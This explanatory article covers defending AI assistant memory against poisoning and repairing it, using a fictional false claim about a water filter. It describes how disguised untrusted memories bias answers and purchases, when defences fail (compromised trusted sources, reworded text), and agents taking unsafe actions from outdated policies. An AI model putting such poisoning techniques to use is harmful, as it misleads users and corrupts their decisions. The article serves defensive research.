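Scoring memories by how trustworthy they look, a popular idea, did badly in a further test. Louck had a model rate each memory for signs of malice and varied the score at which the software blocked a memory. A strict setting stopped all the disguised attacks but also blocked every legitimate action, while a setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of the attacks.

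Louck tested the design's logic with a program that checks every state a small model of the design can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. None of its 3,270 reachable states broke the safety rule. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument partly worked out by hand.

The result holds only if the software labels every source correctly, the confirming sources are independent and nobody else controls the user's approvals. In one test, an attacker who had taken over two independent trusted sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring a third source stopped the attack.

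The software also has to identify which memory influenced an action. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by changing the wording.

Louck's three disguises don't include a user repeating a web page's claim. Suppose the assistant reports the Halden claim and the user replies, "Then I don't want the Halden, because it isn't certified." If the software saves this as the user's own statement, the web page's claim gets the highest level of trust. The software could trust that the user doesn't want the Halden and still treat the reason as unconfirmed, but it would need to separate the two parts of the sentence.

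Louck's guarantee doesn't cover ordinary answers. In the tests, untrusted memories still often biased answers under every defence, including Louck's own. If the user only asks which filter to buy, nothing in this design prevents the assistant from leaving out the Halden. Even an agent's order for a filter might pass the check, because the check looks for an untrusted memory behind a detail of the purchase, such as the seller, and the Halden note only removes one of the options.

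### Checking again before advice or a purchase

The assistant can recheck stored conclusions like the one about the Halden when they would change its advice. When the user asks about the cottage in August, the software finds the note and, because it is unconfirmed and expired, searches for the filter's current status before the assistant recommends anything.

The old note shouldn't influence that search. Xiao and Yu found that models that start from a wrong suggestion sometimes write queries that miss the evidence against it. The software could therefore pass the search to a model that receives only the question "Is the Halden water filter certified?" This seems a sensible precaution, but no study described here has tested it with stored memories.

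Finding several pages that agree isn't enough either. Louck counts two sources as independent only if different organizations run them and they get their information from different places. Three review sites that quote the same installer would count as one source, and none of them would be trusted.

The body that issued a certificate may be its only authoritative source. In that case, Louck's rule would require the assistant to ask the user to approve a purchase even after checking the register. A developer could make an exception for official registers, but a single wrong entry or a convincing fake site could then mislead the assistant. Louck doesn't know how often two independent trusted sources are available for everyday decisions.

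Rechecking a stored claim takes time and removes some of the benefit of having a memory, though the note still helps the assistant know what to look up. A developer could require the check only when a mistake could have serious consequences, such as before making a purchase or giving advice about health or money. Without a new check, the assistant could still mention the claim but wouldn't use it to exclude a product.

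If the register shows a valid certificate, the assistant can recommend the Halden. If the register isn't online, the assistant can include the Halden in its list, explain the unconfirmed report and suggest asking the manufacturer for the certificate number.

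## Removing a stored conclusion after its source proves false

Even after the assistant finds the Halden's valid certificate in the certifying body's register, the false note and anything the assistant saved because of it are still in the memory store, so the next conversation may start from the same error.

### A repair on five records

By then, the store might contain these five invented records. The Corvane is another fictional filter.

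| Record | Text | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Halden has a valid certificate | The register, checked in March; record 2 replaced this record in July |
| 2 | The Halden has lost its certificate | The review site's article |
| 3 | Recommend another brand for the cottage | Record 2 |
| 4 | Shopping plan: one Corvane filter and six cartridges | Record 3, together with the user's budget |
| 5 | Look up the certificate before buying any filter | Record 2, or the user's statement that the cottage's insurer requires a certified filter |

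Either of the two reasons for record 5 would be enough to keep it. The repair takes five steps.

1. Find the false record. The software looks for record 2 by the article's address as well as its wording, since the same article may have left other notes.
2. Find what the assistant derived from it. The list of derived notes in record 2's source record leads to records 3 and 5, and the list for record 3 leads to record 4.
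3. Withdraw the false record and everything derived from it. The software blocks recall of records 2 to 5, then looks for other support. It puts record 5 back because the insurer still requires a certified filter.
4. Restore the earlier value. Record 1 becomes current again, with the new register check as its evidence, because a certificate that was valid in March could have expired since.
5. Test later answers. In new conversations, the developer asks the cottage question, a general question about filters and a question that depends on record 5. If the answers still leave out the Halden, the software has probably missed a copy or a derived note.

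The software should withdraw all the affected records before it rebuilds any of them, because another conversation may use the store in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds its repair method around this order. Systems without such a repair had a 69.8 to 94.3% rate of exposure to invalidated memory, which the method reduced to zero. The result assumes a complete record of which memories influenced which. Removing these records also doesn't prove that the agent behaves differently. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) points out that Zhao and colleagues measured the agent's later actions separately from the repair.

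The shopping plan may already have led to an order. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that revokes derived beliefs but rebuilds summaries and user profiles from the remaining sources. If an agent has already acted, the system reverses the action where possible and otherwise logs it as irreversible. In the Halden case, it might cancel the Corvane order, or at least tell the user of the mistake. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) reruns only the affected steps of a task, so the assistant wouldn't have to repeat the research on the cottage's plumbing.

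### Truth maintenance systems

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief when the reasons fail. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that one program draws the inferences and the truth maintenance system records them as justifications. In Doyle's kind of system, each statement is marked either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When a justification fails, the system redoes the marking for the statements that depend on it.

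De Kleer's own version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. A statement is supported if all the assumptions in at least one of its sets hold. In the Halden case, the assumptions are that the article is right, the budget is as the user described it, and the insurer has the requirement the user mentioned.

| Record | Sets of assumptions | Sets left after rejecting the article |
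|---|---|---|
| 2. The Halden has lost its certificate | {article} | None |
| 3. Recommend another brand | {article} | None |
| 4. Shopping plan | {article, budget} | None |
| 5. Look up the certificate first | {article}, {insurer} | {insurer} |

The software deletes every set that contains the rejected assumption, which leaves records 2 to 4 with no sets and record 5 with one. No one then has to trace the chain from the article to the shopping plan, because the label already includes the original assumption.

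De Kleer's system can also hold contradictory possibilities at once, whereas Doyle's type of system keeps a single consistent set of beliefs. De Kleer wanted this for finding faults in electronic circuits, where the program assumes that each component works and a wrong prediction shows that at least one of those assumptions is false. An assistant is in a similar position when a review site and a register disagree.

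### Why free text is harder to repair

The reasoning programs of the 1980s supplied a justification with each inference. A language model writes sentences, often with no record of what they were based on. *PACMI*, which describes its method as truth maintenance for memory in ordinary language, therefore has to use a model to infer how new evidence relates to old memories. According to *PACMI*, systems with explicit symbols provide a natural upper limit for such methods. *MemTX* can't repair a derivation that was never recorded.

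Summaries make removal harder because they combine claims. A background process might have written, "The user is fitting out a cottage, buys only certified filters and chose a Corvane because the Halden lost its certificate." This sentence combines two true statements about the user with a decision and a false reason for it. The software has to rewrite the sentence rather than mark it as in or out, and the rewrite may drop something true.

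The software also has to recognize when two differently worded notes are about the same thing. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built a store meant to hold one entry for each attribute, such as a person's employer. The model that extracted facts from text created 346 entries for 239 attributes because it named the same attribute in different ways. On natural conversations, a larger model spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 entries, so few new facts were connected to the older facts they replaced. "Halden certificate" and "water filter certification status" could also become separate entries, and correcting one would leave the other unchanged.

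A model that searches for related memories can also withdraw conclusions that still hold. *TRACE* (2026) proposes conflicts in one step and checks each against the original observations in another. In its example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. Similarly, the false note about the certificate is no reason to delete every memory about water filters. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark built on 24 criminal, medical and financial case files, includes questions about which conclusions fail after a fact becomes invalid and which still have independent support.

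### Revocation in five memory systems

Many memory systems revoke an outdated record, marking it as no longer valid instead of deleting it. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested whether five memory systems keep outdated company policies out of later decisions. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent. In one example, the old policy let one person approve a software release, and the new one forbade it.

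They loaded the policies in two ways. In one, they wrote the old and new policies as records in the system's own format and marked the old one as replaced where the system allowed it. In the other, they supplied plain text and relied on the system to detect that the new policy replaced the old one.

| System | Old policy marked by the researchers | System given plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it every time | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
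| Mem0 | Withheld it by default; returned it every time with the filter off | Kept both policies and recorded no revocation |
| LangMem | Deleted it | Kept both and recorded no revocation |
| Cognee | Deleted it | Kept both and recorded no revocation |
| Zep | Can't accept a record that is already revoked | Recorded the revocation in 6 of 9 scenarios but hid it from the application |

When Graphiti and the unfiltered Mem0 returned the old policy, they always ranked it above the new one. Shen and colleagues suggest this happened because the old policies were usually worded more absolutely, which similarity search tends to favour. Agents took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with the unfiltered Mem0.

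Stronger models weren't consistently safer. The rates ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory system. It removes records marked as revoked and then looks for pairs that contradict each other. To decide whether two records are about the same subject, it calculates

overlap = content words in both records / content words in the record that has fewer

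If the overlap is at least 0.45, the guard checks for signs of disagreement, such as different numbers, a negation in only one record, or a pair of opposite words from a fixed list. If it finds any, it withholds the older record. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results to infer age. With one system that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current policy and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

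Where the old policy had a visible mark, the guard was as effective as filtering in the store and allowed no unsafe actions. Without visible marks, the results were mixed. On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. Across all the plain-text tests, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

The guard would handle the Halden case poorly. "The Halden has a valid certificate" and "The Halden has lost its certificate" share two of their three content words, an overlap of 0.67. But neither contains a number or a negation, so the guard would detect the conflict only if its list paired "lost" with "valid". Even then, it would withhold the older record, from March, which is the correct one.

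### When the agent has saved its own decision

Shen and colleagues then let agents save the decisions they had based on the old policy. When the software stored each decision directly as a new record, later agents took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs, even with a filter that withheld revoked records. The filter removed the old policy but left the saved decision in place because the decision itself had not been revoked.

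When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal memory writer instead, it stored only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as outdated. Later agents acted unsafely in 8 to 13% of runs with the filter on. So the damage depends heavily on whether an application deliberately records its agents' decisions, such as "Recommend another brand". Many applications do this to make their work traceable.

A second agent can't provide an independent check if it uses the same store. In a related test without the filter, a reviewing agent asked its own question about the policy. In runs where the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too 96% of the time, and still did so 82% of the time when the first agent saved nothing. The last step of the Halden repair is therefore to compare the assistant's answers with the register, rather than ask another agent on the same store to review them.

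### Restoring the earlier value

After the software withdraws a false claim, it may need the value that the claim replaced. Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases in which a simulated household object had a stated location and an erroneous update then gave a different one. A later message retracted the update without repeating the original location. The system could answer correctly only if it still had the earlier record and could tell which record to restore.

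The researchers' system kept replaced values and recovered the original location in 100% of the cases where it had accepted the error. When the researchers made it delete replaced values, it never recovered it. Each new value had a "supersedes" link to the previous one, so the software only had to go back one link. Two retractions in a row would take it back two links.

Keeping old versions of a fact wasn't enough without a way to restore them. Graphiti still had the original location in every store but never recovered it, because it has no operation that makes an invalidated fact current again. With a store of raw text, the model worked out the right location 98% of the time when the correction came immediately after the error and 92% of the time when 32 unrelated events came between them.

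These were short, regular statements about where objects were. When Qin and Lu applied their method to natural conversations and answered only from the stored values, accuracy was 53%, compared with 69% for searching the original messages. The smaller model they used often missed facts that people mentioned in passing. Keeping the original text as well would therefore be sensible where privacy allows.

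Their system can also record two conflicting claims, report the disagreement and settle it when better evidence arrives. In another 140 cases with two conflicting reports, it answered correctly 97.9% of the time after the evidence arrived, compared with 57.1% for a store of raw text. If the assistant had stored the review site's claim as a challenge to the March register entry, the false claim would not have replaced the correct record.

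### Noticing a change and repairing it

A repair also fails if the system notices that a memory is out of date but derives the wrong new value. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure separately from the failure to notice. The researchers generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for invented people, then changed a source, deleted a record or changed one of the person's definitions. A memory system had to maintain 48 derived items for each person. Most were facts it could read from a record, such as an employer. Six were conclusions it had to calculate, such as the person's important contacts, defined as people they had met at least a set number of times recently.

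For the items that changed, the share of correct answers is

correct answers = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changes the system missed, r is the share of noticed changes it repaired correctly, and a is the share of missed items it still answered correctly, for example because it had derived a new value from a later record. After a change of definitions, two systems had similar scores for different reasons. One noticed no changes and got 7.5% of the affected calculated items right, so it needs a better way to notice changes. The other noticed nearly every change but got only 6.7% right, so it needs a better way to repair them.

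The four open-weight models that Xu and colleagues tested correctly updated at most 25% of the items that had to be recalculated after a source changed. Ordinary program code, which applied the definitions exactly, got at least 91% right. The models did much better on facts they could read directly. Qwen3.5-9B repaired 89% of those, but only 16% of the calculated ones. This suggests that correcting the Halden's certificate should be fairly easy, while updating a note such as "three filters meet all the user's requirements" would be more error-prone.

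A stronger model helped if it had all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 50% of the calculated items when given a selection of records and 92% when given every relevant record, but a single repair could then take more than 44,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 7% with every relevant record, though it closed much of the gap when it wrote a small program for each definition.

One version in the study monitored only the records, or groups of records, that the model had cited when it wrote a memory. It missed 17% of the affected items after a source changed and 32% after a definition changed. Most of these misses involved records that became relevant later or dropped out of a time window. For the Halden, an assistant that monitored only the review site's article could detect a correction there but would miss a new entry in the certifying body's register. The assistant needs to monitor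 the register too, or recheck the claim when it expires.

All of these people and records were synthetic, and the definitions were neat rules about structured data. A real user's idea of a good water filter is vaguer, so even with exact code, somebody would have to decide what the user means.

### What users can see and delete

Most users can't inspect a dependency graph. They have the settings that the product offers, which OpenAI and Anthropic describe on their help pages.

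| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What a user can read | A summary that may omit details and sources; a list of saved memories in the older version | Everything Claude remembers, sorted by topic, according to Anthropic |
| How to correct it | Tell ChatGPT, or edit the summary or saved memory where the product allows it | Tell Claude, or edit the topic |
| Deleting only the conversation | Doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it | Doesn't delete memories made from it |
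| Deleting only the memory | Leaves mentions in past chats | Leaves the conversation, which Claude can search on paid plans |
| Switching memory off | Doesn't delete past chats, which ChatGPT may use again if the user switches memory back on | A pause keeps the memories; a reset deletes them all permanently |

A ChatGPT user who wants to remove the Halden claim therefore has to delete the saved memory and the kitchen conversation it came from. OpenAI also tells users to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The user might also have to find any later conversation in which the assistant repeated the claim. Deleting these conversations would also remove anything useful in them, so it makes sense to try telling ChatGPT that the claim is wrong first.

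ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is a bad choice here. It reduces references to the information but leaves the source in place. OpenAI doesn't say whether the option also stops the information from affecting recommendations. If the information still affects them, the assistant could keep leaving out the Halden without saying why, which would make the error harder to notice.

If Claude's topic list is complete, as Anthropic says, it makes the false note easier to find. But the user still has to recognize that the shopping plan came from the same claim. Neither company's page describes a way to see which memories the assistant derived from another, so users have to find them by searching and guessing.

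On business accounts, if the owner of an organization turns Claude's memory off, existing entries remain, and members can't view or delete them until the owner turns memory back on. Some organizations set a period after which chats expire. If that period also covers memory, Claude deletes entries it hasn't updated during that time. A false note that Claude keeps updating could therefore outlast the conversation that produced it.

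### Keeping old versions and deleting them for privacy

Old versions of a memory help a developer undo a mistake and find out how it happened. For this reason, Qin and Lu's system never deletes anything. But a user who deletes a memory about an illness expects it to be gone, and a hidden copy marked "revoked" would still be a medical record. It could also reappear in an answer if the software didn't check the mark, as happened with Graphiti.

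Derived memories also cause privacy problems. In the test by Xu and colleagues, six existing memory systems answered only 32 to 47% of the affected items correctly after records disappeared. If an item's record was gone, the correct response was to give no value. A plain search of the remaining records, with no stored conclusions, was correct on about 60%. When a simulated person withdrew consent for the use of some information, every memory of derived conclusions that the researchers measured still revealed some of it.

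A builder can offer correction and deletion as separate operations. A correction would hide the old value but keep it for a limited time in case the correction is itself wrong. ChatGPT already offers version history for saved memories on some plans. A deletion would follow the same links as a repair but erase the record's text, its earlier versions and the notes derived from it, and the software couldn't restore them. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

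Keeping a rejected claim about the world longer can help prevent the assistant from storing it again. If the software erases every trace of the Halden claim while the article is still online, the assistant may find the article next month and store the claim as new. A short record that the register contradicted the article on a certain date would let the memory writer reject the claim. The record wouldn't have to mention the user, the cottage or the shopping plan.
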